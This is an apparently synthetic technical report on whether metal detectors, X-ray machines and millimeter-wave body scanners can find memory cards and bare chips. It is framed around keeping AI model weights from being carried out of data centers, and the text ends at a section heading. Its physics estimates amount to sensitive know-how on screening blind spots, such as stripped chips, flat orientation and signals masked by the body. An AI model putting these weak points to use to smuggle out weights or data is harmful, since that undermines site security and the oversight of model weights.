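# How well metal detectors, X-ray machines and body scanners find memory cards and other small storage media

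## Small storage media and the machines used to look for them

Security screening is the search of people and their belongings at the boundary of a controlled area. Airports, courthouses and prisons screen mainly to stop weapons and contraband. Some computing sites screen to control small objects that can carry data in or out. Small storage media are microSD and SD cards, USB sticks, bare memory chips and similar data-holding parts a few centimeters long or less. The machines sold for finding them are largely the same metal detectors, X-ray machines and body scanners that airports and prisons already use.

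A site can screen people on entry to keep blank media out, on exit to keep data in, or both. A visitor who arrives with a memory card may have forgotten about it, and a guard can put it in a locker. On the way out, the same card may hold a copy of valuable data, so an alarm may indicate theft. Exit screening also has to cover objects that no visitor brought in, such as memory chips from the site's servers and laptops. If a site screens both ways, a smuggled card has to get past the machines twice, but the two checks are not independent, because whatever made the card hard to find on entry will usually make it hard to find on exit.

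Data centers where companies train and run large AI models have reason to care about storage media carried both in and out. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are most of what an outsider would need to run a copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes.

### The objects

The measurements below come from manufacturers: Kingston's *microSDHC/microSDXC memory card* (2021) for the microSD card, Sony for the SD card and Sandisk (2025) for the USB stick. Sandisk markets the stick as the smallest one-terabyte model with a USB-C plug. The bare chip's measurements are estimates, explained further down.

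| Object | Dimensions (mm) | Weight | Largest capacity (2026) | Where the metal is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card | 15 × 11 × 1.0 | 0.5 g or less | 2 TB | thin copper layers, contacts, bond wires |
| SD card | 32 × 24 × 2.1 | 2 g | 2 TB | the same, plus a steel case on a few models |
| Small USB-C stick | 18.5 × 15.7 × 13.6 | 3 g | 1 TB | plug shell, circuit board |
| Bare memory chip | smaller than a microSD card, a fraction of a millimeter thick | under about 40 mg | roughly 60 to 250 GB | microscopic wiring |

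Two terabytes is an ordinary retail capacity for a microSD card. *Enjoy exceptional value on this 2TB Team Group Pro+ microSD card* (Jennings, 2026) reported a price of $289.99 in late November. Sandisk showed a 4 TB microSD card and an 8 TB SD card at the Computex trade fair, two years after first unveiling the 8 TB card, according to *Massive 8TB SD cards are set to ship 'shortly'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Neither was on sale yet, and *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!* (Digital Camera World, 2026) reported that samples were almost ready to ship. The SD Association, the industry body behind the format, states that multi-terabyte cards of this new class already ship, which seems to conflict with these reports. Tom's Hardware also found no device on the market that could read them. The new class allows for up to 128 TB. Because the card's outline stays the same as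 capacity grows, future cards will hold more data but be no easier to find.

Sources disagree on the weight of a microSD card. Kingston lists 0.5 g as typical, while an encyclopedia page hosted by PrivacyTools gives about 0.25 g. A solid block of silicon with the card's outer dimensions would weigh just under 0.4 g, and much of the card is lighter plastic, so Kingston's figure looks rounded up.

Very little of that weight is metal. According to a patent text on Justia, a flash memory card usually has silicon chips on a rigid base with a conductive layer etched on one or both sides, a molding compound that encases them, and contact fingers exposed on the underside. The conductive layers are copper, and the contacts have a thin gold plating. An ordinary microSD card has eight contacts and an ordinary SD card has nine, though SD Association's *An Introduction to SD Standards* lists up to 17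 and 27 for the fastest versions. Two copper layers, each 20 micrometers thick and covering the whole face of a microSD card, would weigh about 60 mg. That thickness is an assumption, and etching removes some of the copper, but the total is probably tens of milligrams.

The rest is mostly silicon and plastic. Bunnie Studios' *On MicroSD Problems* describes how an engineer tracing a bad batch dissolved the cases of seven microSD cards with nitric acid. The cards contained flash memory, a controller chip and fine bond wires, and in six of the seven the chips were stacked. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Enhancement of multi-layer stacking in micro-SD cards* describes stacks that grew from 9 layers to 17 and then to 33, counting the controller.

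Those stacks give a rough idea of what one bare chip can hold. If a 2 TB card contained 32 memory chips, each would store about 62 GB. PC Gamer's *Western Digital will be shipping 4TB SD cards in 2025* describes a solid-state drive with eight chips in each flash package. If the 2 TB card contained eight chips, each would store 250 GB. A chip 0.1 mm thick that covered the card's whole face would weigh less than 40 mg.

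How much metal comes with a chip depends mostly on its packaging. Material declarations for two small radio chips, which are not memory chips, illustrate the difference. Nordic Semiconductor's *Material Composition* (2019) lists about 4.3 mg of silicon, less than 0.2 mg of copper and less than 1 mg of tin for a nearly bare chip. A related chip in a conventional package weighs 104 mg, including a 49 mg copper-alloy frame (Nordic Semiconductor, 2019). A memory chip can therefore contain almost no metal or be nearly half metal, depending on whether someone has removed it from its package.

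Of these objects, USB sticks are the easiest for a metal detector to find, because the plug has a metal shell. The rest is usually a plastic case, a circuit board and a few chips. The part that holds the data can be far smaller than the stick. Hackaday's *USB Flash Drive Reveals Strange SD Card Heart* (2020) describes a stick that stored its data on an entire microSD card, soldered in and used as a raw memory chip. When a metal detector finds a stick, it is mostly detecting the plug. Similarly, a detector's success with the stainless steel SD cards that the SD Association mentions implies little about whether it can find a plastic one.

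### The machines

A walk-through metal detector creates a changing magnetic field, which drives eddy currents in any conductor that passes through. The detector senses the magnetic field these currents produce. The strength of the currents depends on the metal's size, shape and conductivity. Magnetic metals also disturb the detector's field directly. The body hardly interferes with detection, which is the great advantage of these detectors. *Metal Detection*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that they can and do find objects in body cavities and under the skin. They cannot identify what they find, and they barely respond to plastic and silicon.

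The handheld metal detector works on the same principle, in a wand that a guard moves a few centimeters from the body. At this short distance it can detect much smaller objects, and according to NIST, some wands adjust finely enough to respond to large dental fillings. However, manufacturers have seen the signal from the same test object change by a factor of 20 to 300 as it turned from its least to its most detectable position. A memory card is flat, so its signal should also vary with orientation, though nobody made those measurements with cards. Detection also depends on whether the guard covers the whole body, which takes time.

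A ferromagnetic detector is a passive sensor that emits no field and responds when magnetic metal, such as iron or nickel, moves past it. It does not respond to copper, gold or aluminum. It is a type of magnetometer, a term people often misapply to ordinary metal detectors. Paulter (2002), in *The National Institute of Justice Standards for Hand-Held and Walk-Through Metal Detectors*, explains that a magnetometer measures magnetic fields, while a metal detector generates one. The only magnetic metal in a memory card is probably a trace of nickel beneath the gold on the contacts, so the detector has little to respond to. A steel plug shell may produce a stronger response, depending on the grade of steel.

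Baggage X-ray machines measure how much of an X-ray beam gets through a bag. The National Academies' *Airport Passenger Screening Using Millimeter Wave Machines* (2017) explains that most of them work in transmission, with the target directly between the source and the detector. Dense or thick material casts a darker shadow, and metal casts a darker one than plastic. The machine can image objects without metal, so a memory card does appear in principle. But the card is hard to recognize because its shadow is small and overlaps with whatever else lies along the same line, and a bag with a laptop in it already contains many circuit boards and chips.

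Millimeter-wave scanners image the surface beneath a person's clothing with radio waves a few millimeters to about a centimeter long. Active models send out weak waves and record the reflections; passive ones, as FDA's *Products for Security Screening of People* explains, pick up the natural emissions of a warm body. Microwave Journal's *mmWave and UWB Security Screening Systems* says such scanners can detect materials including plastics, ceramics, powders and liquids, which is an advantage when looking for a memory card, since it is mostly plastic. But the waves do not get far into the body, so the scanners cannot show an object inside it. A card one millimeter thick also stands out very little from the skin behind it, so finding it depends critically on the scanner's resolution. Many scanners use automatic target recognition, software that marks suspicious spots so that no guard has to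 read the image.

The transmission X-ray body scanner sends a low dose of X-rays through the whole person and can show objects inside the body. The "backscatter" scanners that US airports introduced in 2008 instead built an image from X-rays bouncing off the person. The transmission scanner's dose limits how often it can scan the same person. The American safety standard that the FDA page cites allows a person 250 microsieverts of screening dose in a year. Employees scanned every workday could come near this limit, though airport passengers rarely do. To stay within it, an employee scanned on leaving work 250 days a year could receive at most one microsievert per scan, or half that if also scanned on entry.

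### Thresholds, detections and false alarms

A metal detector sounds an alarm when its signal exceeds a set level, called the detection threshold. This threshold determines the smallest object that can set off the alarm under given conditions. The probability of detection is the share of passes with a target object that cause an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of people or bags without a target object that cause one.

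Suppose a site tests a portal with 100 passes by people carrying a USB stick and 100 by people without one. With the threshold at 10, in the machine's units, the alarm sounds for 60 of the passes with a stick and 5 of those without, so the probability of detection is 60% and the false alarm rate is 5%. If the site lowers the threshold to 6, the same passes still set off the alarm, and so do those with signals between 6 and 10, say 25 with a stick and 15 without. The rates become 85% and 20%. Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so in practice both rates rise together. If 1,000 people leave in a day and one of them has a stick, the lower threshold raises the chance of catching that person from 60% to 85% and the number of innocent people stopped from about 50 to about 200.

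The standards Paulter describes, written for the US National Institute of Justice, set limits on both rates. A detector must find its test object in 50 consecutive trials at the detector's weakest spot. Paulter treats this as a detection probability of 100%, though at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 94%. A walk-through detector may alarm in no more than 5 of 25 trials on harmless items such as watches, belt buckles, eyeglasses and the metal shanks in shoes.

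That second requirement applies only to portals set for guns and knives. A gun gives a much stronger signal than a watch, so a threshold can be set between the two. A microSD card almost certainly gives a weaker signal than a watch, in which case no threshold on signal strength alone will catch the card and let the watch through. A site can instead ask people to take off their watches. Removing metal and other items before screening, called divestment, reduces false alarms without changing the threshold, but it requires time and trays. The remaining alarms lead to a secondary search with a wand, a pat-down or another scan.

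### Equipment built for other targets

Engineers designed and tested most of this equipment to find things other than small storage media, and this is the main difficulty. The FDA page describes people screening as a search for concealed weapons, explosives or other contraband. According to the National Academies, US airports introduced body scanners as part of a strategy to keep weapons and explosives off airliners. Prisons face a problem closer to that of a computing site, since a very small object can matter there. But among contraband, NIST singles out cigarette packs and phones, which are many times the size of a memory card.

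According to Paulter's account of the metal detector standards, the smallest test objects for a walk-through portal are replicas of a handcuff key, a screwdriver bit and a .22 caliber round, all compact pieces of metal. A "very small" class, which includes a short section of pen refill and the blade of a disposable razor, applies only to handheld detectors. The standard excludes portals from this class because a portal sensitive enough for these objects "would be constantly alarming" from interference. A microSD card, with its tens of milligrams of copper in thin sheets, probably has less metal than the razor blade. Paulter describes no trial with storage media, so this is an inference from other small objects, and detector designs have changed since 2002. Certification under these standards covers objects such as handcuff keys but not memory cards, so a site has to test its own portal with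 cards to know how well it detects them.

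## What physics predicts for metal detectors

Certifying a detector with handcuff keys does not show how much weaker a memory card's signal is than a key's. Eddy-current theory can give a rough estimate, because the response of a simple piece of metal depends only on its shape, size and material and on how fast the field changes. Experiments have tested this theory on spheres, discs, cylinders, coins and landmine parts, so any conclusion drawn from them about storage media is an inference.

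### From the coil to the alarm

An induction detector passes an alternating current through a coil, producing a magnetic field that reverses at the same frequency. NIST puts this frequency nominally between 100 Hz and 10 MHz for metal detectors. The field drives eddy currents around closed loops in metal, and these loops behave like a small coil, producing their own alternating field. A receiving coil turns the combined field into a voltage. The detector removes the part that comes straight from the transmitter, then compares the rest with the threshold.

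*Detection and Characterisation of Conductive Objects Using Electromagnetic Induction* (Elson, Meraki and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar chain built on a tabletop, with a magnetic field sensor in place of the receiving coil. The transmitting coil had 60 turns and a radius of 8 cm. It produced 1.09 microtesla at the sensor 48 cm away, about 2% of the Earth's field. A second coil canceled that field at the sensor, so when the researchers placed an aluminum cylinder 4 cm across between the transmitting coil and the sensor, the signal that appeared came from the cylinder. *Combining Electromagnetic Spectroscopy and Ground-Penetrating Radar for the Detection of Anti-Personnel Landmines* (Marsh, van Verre and colleagues, 2019) describes another common arrangement, in which the receiving coil has two windings connected in opposition so that the transmitter's field induces almost no net voltage.

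The object's field has a strength and a phase, the angle by which it is out of step with the transmitter's field. Thin or poorly conducting objects have a phase of about 90 degrees. Thick, highly conductive objects have a phase close to 180 degrees, so their field directly opposes the transmitter's. The aluminum cylinder's phase moved from about 90 degrees toward 180 as the frequency rose from 10 Hz to 1 kHz. The phase of a steel cylinder of the same size stayed within 20 degrees of the transmitter's over the same range, because most of its field came from magnetization. A detector that measures phase can therefore distinguish many steel objects from aluminum ones.

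### Size, thickness and frequency

Eddy currents weaken the field that drives them, so a changing field fades with depth inside a metal. The skin depth is the depth at which the field has dropped to 37% of its surface strength. It equals 1/√(πfμσ), where f is the frequency, μ the metal's magnetic permeability and σ its electrical conductivity. *Shielding of an Imperfect Metallic Thin Circular Disk* (Lovat, Burghignoli and colleagues, 2020) uses a conductivity of 57 million siemens per meter for copper, which gives a skin depth of 2.1 mm at 1 kHz, 0.67 mm at 10 kHz and 0.21 mm at 100 kHz. A memory card's copper layers, probably tens of micrometers thick, are much thinner than any of these depths.

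From a distance, the strength of an object's eddy currents comes down to one quantity, the magnetic moment m. It is the current in each loop multiplied by the area the loop encloses, added up over all the loops. For two simple shapes of non-magnetic metal in a uniform field, its size is:

| Object | Low-frequency limit | High-frequency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | m = 2πσωBa⁵/15 | m = 2πa³H |
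| Thin disc facing the field | m = πσωBta⁴/8 | m = 8a³H/3 |

Here a is the radius of the sphere or disc, t is the disc's thickness, and ω is 2πf. B is the strength of the transmitter's field at the object in teslas. H is the same field in amperes per meter, which is B divided by the constant μ₀.

The low-frequency formulas can be derived in a few steps. Meeker (2007) explains in *Force on NdFeB disc magnets including eddy current effects* that the current density in a thin disc grows in proportion to the distance r from the center. It equals σωBr/2, so a narrow ring of width dr carries a current of σωBtr dr/2. The ring encloses an area of πr². Multiplying each ring's current by its area and adding up the results from the center to the edge gives πσωBta⁴/8. Adding up the thin discs of different radii that make up a sphere gives 2πσωBa⁵/15.

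At high frequencies, the eddy currents grow until they cancel the transmitter's field inside the sphere, or the part of the field that would pass through the disc. They cannot grow further, so the formulas depend only on the object's radius, not on its conductivity or thickness. The sphere's limit follows from the exact solution in *The metallic sphere in a uniform ac magnetic field* (Honke and Bidinosti, 2018), and the disc's limit follows from the result for a perfectly screening disc in *Magnetic-field and current-density distributions in thin-film superconducting rings and disks*. According to calculations by Lovat and colleagues, a real copper disc shields less than a perfect one at low frequencies and approaches it as the frequency rises.

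Experiments support the formulas. Honke and Bidinosti measured 9.5 mm spheres of aluminum, brass, tungsten carbide and stainless steel between 25 Hz and 102 kHz, and the exact solution fitted all four, with small deviations for the steel. In *Unshielded portable optically pumped magnetometer for the remote detection of conductive objects*, Rushton, Pyragius and colleagues (2022) tested aluminum discs 4 mm thick and 1 to 5 cm across at 10.5 kHz, where the skin depth in their alloy was about 1 mm. The signal grew with the cube of the diameter, as the high-frequency formulas predict. When the discs were about halfway between the coil and the sensor, the sphere formula overestimated the signal by roughly a quarter.

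### A sphere and a card-sized disc

A copper disc 10 mm across and 35 µm thick can represent the metal in a microSD card. It weighs about 25 mg, and a card probably contains tens of milligrams of copper. An aluminum sphere 8 mm across can represent a small compact object. It weighs about 0.7 g, nearly thirty times as much as the disc. The table gives the ratio of each object's moment to H, in units of volume. The sphere's values are for pure aluminum, with a conductivity of 37 million siemens per meter. The disc's values at 1, 10 and 100 kHz are approximate because they come from a simple curve that joins its two limits.

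| Frequency | Sphere (mm³) | Copper disc (mm³) | Sphere ÷ disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 114 | 3.9 | 29 |
| 10 kHz | 294 | 38 | 8 |
| 100 kHz | 365 | 250 | 1.5 |
| High-frequency limit | 402 | 333 | 1.2 |

In the low-frequency limit, the disc's response is about 32 times weaker than the sphere's. (With the alloy that Rushton and colleagues used, which conducts less well than pure aluminum, the factor would be about 22.) In the high-frequency limit, the two responses are nearly equal, although the disc contains a small fraction of the metal in the sphere. The sphere moves from one regime to the other at around 3 kHz, and the disc at around 90 kHz. A detector that works at a few kilohertz therefore gets most of the maximum response from a small solid object but only a few percent of the maximum from the disc.

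The disc model overestimates a card's signal, because manufacturers etch a card's copper into separate tracks and pads, and eddy currents cannot cross the gaps between them. Marsh and colleagues used the same effect when they cut slots across the metal antennas in their landmine detector to limit eddy currents.

Dividing the copper into smaller pieces can greatly weaken the signal because the low-frequency response depends on the fourth power of the radius. Cutting a disc into 100 smaller discs with the same total area reduces its response by a factor of 100 at low frequencies and about 10 at high ones. A microSD card's face has about twice the area of the 10 mm disc, so two unbroken 20 µm layers across the whole card would give about five times the disc's low-frequency signal. If etching left only islands 1 mm across, the same two layers would give about a fortieth of the disc's signal.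 The islands would also need frequencies of around a megahertz to reach their high-frequency limit. A real card should fall between these extremes, depending on the size of its largest continuous area of copper. A card made up mostly of narrow tracks would give a much weaker signal than the disc.

The silicon in a memory card adds almost nothing to the card's response to a metal detector. *Detection of low-conductivity objects using eddy current measurements with an optical magnetometer* (Jensen, Zugenmaier and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier imaging of semiconductor samples with conductivities of 500 to 10,000 siemens per meter. Even at the top of that range, a 0.8 mm layer of silicon would respond about 250 times more weakly at low frequencies than a 35 µm layer of copper of the same width. A bare memory chip, whose only metal is its microscopic wiring, should therefore be much harder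 to detect than a whole card.

The metal shell of a USB stick's plug should give a stronger signal than a memory card because it forms a continuous loop about a centimeter across, around which eddy currents can flow. Elson and colleagues found that hollow aluminum and steel cylinders gave nearly the same signal as solid ones of the same outer size. Their cylinders had walls 4 mm thick, however, and a plug's shell is far thinner, so its signal would be less like that of a solid piece at low frequencies.

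### Why the threshold cannot go arbitrarily low

The detector's alarm threshold has to stay above the signals from noise, harmless metal and the body, while a memory card's signal changes with its orientation and position.

Orientation affects flat objects most. In a thin plate, only the part of the field perpendicular to its face drives eddy currents, as *Lenz effect in conductive nonmagnetic objects moved in MRI environments* (2025) explains in its analysis of a rotating disc. Tilting the plate weakens the eddy currents and turns their field away from the receiving coil. If the transmitting and receiving coils point the same way, a 60-degree tilt halves the signal through each effect, leaving a quarter of it. A portal needs several coils whose fields point in different directions to have a reasonable chance of detecting a flat object, and each extra channel is another source of noise and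 false alarms. According to Paulter, Larson and Ely (2018) in *Spherical Test Objects for Hand-held Metal Detector Characterization*, a slightly misaligned test object can make a detector look better in laboratory tests than it is, so they propose spheres.

The signal depends on the distance from the transmitting coil to the object and the distance from the object to the receiving coil. When both distances are large compared with the coils, the signal falls with the cube of each. In a passage 76 cm wide with small coils on either side, an object 8 cm from one side would give about 19 times the signal of the same object in the middle. Coils 60 cm across would almost remove that difference along the line between their centers, but large coils also pick up more of the body and surroundings.

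In their experiment, Rushton and colleagues detected a 1.5 cm aluminum disc about 25 cm from both coil and sensor, with a signal roughly 20 times the noise. They estimated that the smallest detectable disc would be about 0.7 cm across. Those discs were 4 mm thick. By the formulas above, the 35 µm copper disc in the same position would produce at most about 0.7 picotesla. The noise was about 2 picotesla for signals that directly oppose the transmitter and about 7 picotesla for signals at 90 degrees, where most of the thin disc's response would be. The disc's signal would therefore have been about ten times too weak for their setup to detect. A stronger transmitter would increase the signal, so this does not set a limit for commercial portals.

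Those noise figures also assume that the sensor can average for a full second. Someone walking at 1 m/s, about the speed NIST used to map the sensitivity of portals, crosses half a meter of field in half a second. Random noise falls with the square root of the averaging time, so cutting the time from one second to a tenth of a second makes the noise about three times larger. The sensor also has to respond fast enough. Rushton and colleagues estimated that their sensor could follow an object moving at up to 0.9 m/s, while an ordinary magnetic sensor with a wider bandwidth could follow one at up to 22.5 m/s. Asking people to walk slowly, or to stop inside the portal, increases sensitivity but reduces throughput.

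Nearby metal and electrical equipment add their own signals. In the laboratory of Rushton and colleagues, the 50 Hz field from the mains supply varied by about 21 nanotesla, thousands of times more than the signal from a 1 cm disc halfway between coil and sensor. Active cancellation reduced this to 2.5 nanotesla, and measuring at a different frequency excluded most of the rest. A computing site, with its heavy power cabling, may well be noisier. Moving metal, such as a swinging door, is harder to deal with than stationary metal because the electronics can subtract a constant signal but not a changing one. If the signal from a person's watch changes by 10% as their arm swings, that change alone could exceed the signal from a card.

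The body also conducts electricity. Jensen and colleagues put the conductivity of heart tissue at about 1 siemens per meter or less, tens of millions of times lower than copper's. In experiments using salt water as a substitute, they found that the signal grew in proportion to both conductivity and frequency. A torso's size compensates for its low conductivity, because a sphere's response grows with the fifth power of its radius. At low frequencies, a sphere 30 cm across with a conductivity of 0.2 siemens per meter, a plausible average for the body, would have about 13 times the moment of the copper disc. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because people are not spheres and a portal's field is not uniform.

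The body can therefore produce almost no signal in a portal set for guns and still produce a larger one than a memory card. A 10% difference between two people's body signals would be larger than the disc's entire signal. At low frequencies, phase doesn't help separate the thin disc from the torso, because both respond at about 90 degrees. Raising the frequency is not a simple remedy, because the disc's response levels off while the body's keeps growing. By the same estimate, the body's signal is about 20 times the disc's at 100 kHz and 150 times at 1 MHz. Dividing the portal into zones reduces the problem, because each zone responds mainly to part of the body.

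### What a wand gains and loses

Moving a small coil close to the object reduces several of these limits. For example, a wand with a coil 10 cm across, passing 3 cm from a card, would produce a signal about 250 times stronger than a portal with coils 60 cm across, each 38 cm from the card, if both used the same current and number of turns. Portals make up part of this difference with larger currents and more turns. The wand also responds to much less of the body at a time, and a guard can turn it or pass over the same spot again in case a flat object is lying at a bad angle.

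That advantage disappears quickly with distance. If the guard holds the wand 10 cm away instead of 3 cm, the signal drops by a factor of about 50. Thick clothing or a hurried pass can remove most of the advantage, and an object inside the body is farther away still.

The small coil also covers little area at a time. An adult has roughly 1.8 square meters of skin, so covering it all with a strip 10 cm wide would take 18 m of scanning. At 30 cm per second that takes a minute, not counting overlap between strips or time for the person to turn around and lift their feet. A wand is therefore practical for a secondary search of a particular area, but slow as the main check for everyone.

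### Ferromagnetic detectors

A ferromagnetic detector has no transmitting coil. The Earth's field, 30 to 60 microtesla, magnetizes iron and nickel, and many steel objects also keep some permanent magnetization. As such an object moves past, it slightly changes the field at the sensor. Because the Earth's steady field is much stronger than the object's, the sensor has to respond to changes in the field, so a stationary object gives almost no signal.

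The sphere formula shows why copper has no effect on these detectors. At zero frequency there are no eddy currents, and the moment becomes 4πa³H(μᵣ − 1)/(μᵣ + 2), where μᵣ is the metal's relative permeability, a measure of how strongly it magnetizes. For copper and aluminum, μᵣ is almost exactly 1, so the moment is almost zero. For a strongly magnetic sphere, the moment approaches 4πa³H, twice the limit for eddy currents. *Polarisation of radio-frequency magnetic fields in magnetic induction measurements* (2024) calculates that for conducting spheres, magnetization dominates at low frequencies, while at high frequencies magnetic and non-magnetic spheres of the same size respond alike.

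A compact steel object's magnetic moment depends little on the steel's μᵣ, as long as the steel is clearly magnetic. Honke and Bidinosti measured a μᵣ of about 16 for 440C stainless steel, and Elson and colleagues found about 50 for their own sample of the same grade. The formula gives same-sized spheres of the two samples moments within about 15% of each other.

These detectors have two advantages over induction portals. Body tissue is practically non-magnetic, so the torso does not interfere with detection. The Earth's field is also equally strong everywhere in the passage, so only the distance between the object and the sensor weakens the signal. Doubling that distance reduces the signal by a factor of 8, whereas doubling the object's distance from both coils of an induction detector with small coils reduces it by a factor of 64.

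Small storage media are hard for a ferromagnetic detector to find because they contain so little magnetic metal. If the nickel under a microSD card's gold contacts is 3 µm thick and covers 20 square millimeters, it weighs about half a milligram, and some kinds of nickel plating are barely magnetic because they contain phosphorus. If the card has small ceramic capacitors, they often also contain some nickel. A bare memory chip has almost no magnetic metal. A USB plug with a half-gram shell of magnetic steel has about a thousand times as much magnetic metal as the card's contacts, but many plugs use stainless steels that are only weakly magnetic. A ferromagnetic detector should therefore find some USB sticks and miss others that look the same, and it is a poor choice for memory cards or bare chips.

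### Landmines and recognition by frequency

Landmine clearance is the closest measured comparison to the search for memory cards. According to Marsh and colleagues, modern antipersonnel mines typically contain only a few grams of metal, so detectors have to be extremely sensitive and therefore also respond to shrapnel and scrap. The paper cites a United Nations report that deminers dig up 100 to 300 harmless metal items for every mine. Demining is still easier than screening people with a portal in two ways. A few grams is about a hundred times the metal in a memory card, and deminers can move slowly over ground that stays still.

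Their own experiment used a sand tank, a 50-cent euro coin and three imitation mines with minimal metal. The detector measured the response at six frequencies from 3.81 to 22.87 kHz. It located the coin and two of the mines, with the metal 7 to 10 cm from the detector head, but one of those mines barely stood out from the noise. It missed the third mine, whose metal was 19.5 cm away. The paper concludes that the detector needs improvement for small metal parts 10 to 15 cm away. Those distances are shorter than the distance from the side of a portal to the middle of the passage.

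The results improved when the team added ground-penetrating radar, which also responds to a mine's plastic. With a fixed threshold for each sensor, the system detected only the coin. When strong evidence from one sensor lowered the threshold for the other, it detected three of the four objects, and when it also used depth it detected all four. The team set these rules using the same four objects, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't establish its reliability. Field results with other combined detectors are better evidence of reliability. One called MINEHOUND rejected an average of 92% of harmless metal over a three-year trial in Cambodia. A computing site could combine a metal detector and a body scanner in the same way, since a memory card is mostly plastic and silicon.

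Using several frequencies also helps identify an object, because its response changes with frequency in a way that depends on its size, shape and metal. Honke and Bidinosti demonstrated this with four Canadian one-cent coins that all looked like copper. One was nearly pure copper, two were copper-plated zinc and one was copper-plated steel, and their response curves clearly separated the three types. A portal that could do the same might ignore a belt buckle and still sound an alarm for an object with a weaker response, which would allow a lower threshold without as many false alarms.

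Researchers recognize an object at any angle by using its magnetic polarizability tensor, a three-by-three table of numbers that gives the object's moment for a field from any direction. *Identification of Metallic Objects using Spectral Magnetic Polarizability Tensor Signatures* (2021) builds on earlier work that measured these tensors and classified objects in walk-through portals. *Generalised Magnetic Polarizability Tensors* (2017) points out that a portal's coils are so close to the person that the usual formula for a small, distant coil is inaccurate, and that the field can vary considerably across an object. This variation matters less for a card than for a gun because a card is so small, but the software still needs an accurate map of the field.

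More recent work has concentrated on classifying objects. *How far are two symmetric matrices from commuting?* (2025) uses a library of 1,000 objects, with responses at 100 frequencies, to train two kinds of statistical classifier. Its five example classes are British coins, pendants, kitchen knives, screwdrivers and simplified guns, all of which contain far more metal than a memory card. The responses come from computer models of the objects, not from tests with people walking through a portal.

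The most informative frequencies for a card would be those where its response changes from one regime to the other, around 90 kHz for the copper disc and around a megahertz for copper broken into 1 mm islands. Both are well above the frequencies in the landmine experiment, and in this range the body's signal is many times stronger than the card's. Landmine detectors face a similar background from magnetic minerals in the soil, but that signal is mostly in step with the transmitter, so Marsh and colleagues could avoid much of it by using only the part of the received signal that is 90 degrees out of step. A portal can't use this method, because that part would include the body's signal as well as the card's.

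## What physics predicts for body scanners and X-ray machines

The copper in a memory card is so thin that it barely disturbs the slowly changing field of a metal detector, but it reflects nearly all of a wave at tens of gigahertz. At 27 GHz, copper's skin depth is about 0.4 µm, a small fraction of the thickness of a 20 µm layer. With a millimeter-wave scanner, the difficulty is distinguishing the card's small, flat reflecting surface from the skin, cloth and buttons around it. In an X-ray image, the card is a faint shadow among darker ones. The experiments behind these predictions used foil strips, mannequins and human skin, so the results for memory cards are inferences.

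### How a millimeter-wave scanner forms an image

Most body scanners in service are active, according to *Extended Field-of-View Passive mmWave Imaging Using Implicit Neural Representations* (2026). The National Academies describe one of them, the ProVision, which is widely used in US airports. The person stands with arms raised between two masts, each with about 200 transmitting and 200 receiving antennas. The masts swing through 120 degrees in 1.3 seconds, one covering the front of the body and the other the back. Each mast records 224 vertical lines about 6 mm apart, with 383 samples per line, or about 86,000 samples.

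At each position, the scanner records the strength and phase of the reflection over a range of frequencies. A computer then focuses these signals, as a lens focuses light. For each point in the space around the person, it calculates how far a wave would travel from the transmitting antenna to that point and back to the receiver. It shifts each recorded signal to compensate for that distance and adds the signals together. If something at that point reflected the waves, the shifted signals are in step and their sum is large; otherwise they mostly cancel.

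Other scanners have no moving parts. Covering a two-square-meter panel at 2 mm intervals would take half a million antenna positions. Gumbmann's *Security Scanner QPS* describes a Rohde & Schwarz scanner that instead uses a sparse array, in which many receivers record the reflection from each transmitter. A thousand transmitters and a thousand receivers give a million pairs. Microwave Journal reports that each panel of this scanner collects its data in about 24 milliseconds, which leaves the person little time to move and blur the image.

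The guard usually sees only the output of automatic target recognition, either a marked spot on a generic outline of a person or the message "OK". The National Research Council's *Assessment of Millimeter-Wave and Terahertz Technology* (2007) divides recognition into stages, from detecting an object, through classifying it as a threat, to identifying it. Identification requires a catalog of images of the target in many orientations. Software trained on weapons and explosives may have no such images of memory cards.

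### How many resolution cells a card covers

Lateral resolution is the smallest distance across the image at which two objects appear separate. McMakin, Sheen and colleagues, in *New Improvements to Millimeter-Wave Body Scanners*, give it as λ/(4 sin(θ/2)), where λ is the wavelength at the middle of the band and θ is the width of the antenna's beam. A 60-degree beam gives a resolution of half a wavelength, the usual practical limit. Depth resolution is the same measure along the line of sight. It equals c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the difference between the highest and lowest frequencies.

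The table gives the results of both formulas for a microSD card of 15 × 11 × 1 mm, assuming a 60-degree beam. A resolution cell is a square whose sides equal the lateral resolution. Microwave Journal lists frequencies of 20 to 40 GHz for the current ProVision and 70 to 80 GHz for the Rohde & Schwarz scanner.

| Band | Lateral resolution | Depth resolution | Cells the card covers | Card thickness ÷ depth resolution |
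|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–30 GHz | 5.6 mm | 25 mm | about 5 | 4% |
| 20–40 GHz | 5.0 mm | 7.5 mm | about 7 | 13% |
| 70–80 GHz | 2.0 mm | 15 mm | about 41 | 7% |

At 24 to 30 GHz, the card appears as a blob about three cells long and two wide, which is enough to show that something is there but hardly enough to tell a card from a coin. At 70 to 80 GHz, it covers eight times as many cells and may look like a rectangle. Some companies use much lower frequencies, between 3.1 and 10.6 GHz, where half a wavelength is about 22 mm and the whole card fits inside one cell.

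None of these bands can separate the card's front surface from the skin behind it. Resolving 1 mm in depth would take a bandwidth of 150 GHz. The front surface of a USB stick 13.6 mm thick is easier to separate from the skin, because the stick is nearly as thick as one depth cell at 70 to 80 GHz and almost as thick as two at 20 to 40 GHz.

Measurements roughly agree with the lateral formula. *Ka Band Holographic Imaging System Based on Linear Frequency Modulation Radar* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a full-body prototype that works from 27.0 to 32.8 GHz. Its theoretical resolution limit is about 4.6 mm, and it separated metal strips 6 mm wide, or 5 mm wide when they ran diagonally. Under a woolen coat the resolution worsened to 7 mm, so a microSD card would cover only three or four resolution cells.

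An object smaller than the scanner's resolution can still appear in the image, just as a distant lamp is visible at night. The prototype detected a foil strip 2 mm wide in both orientations and a 1 mm strip in only one. The strips were 30 cm long and lay on plastic foam, which reflects very little. A memory card on skin has to stand out against a much brighter background.

### Contrast and edges

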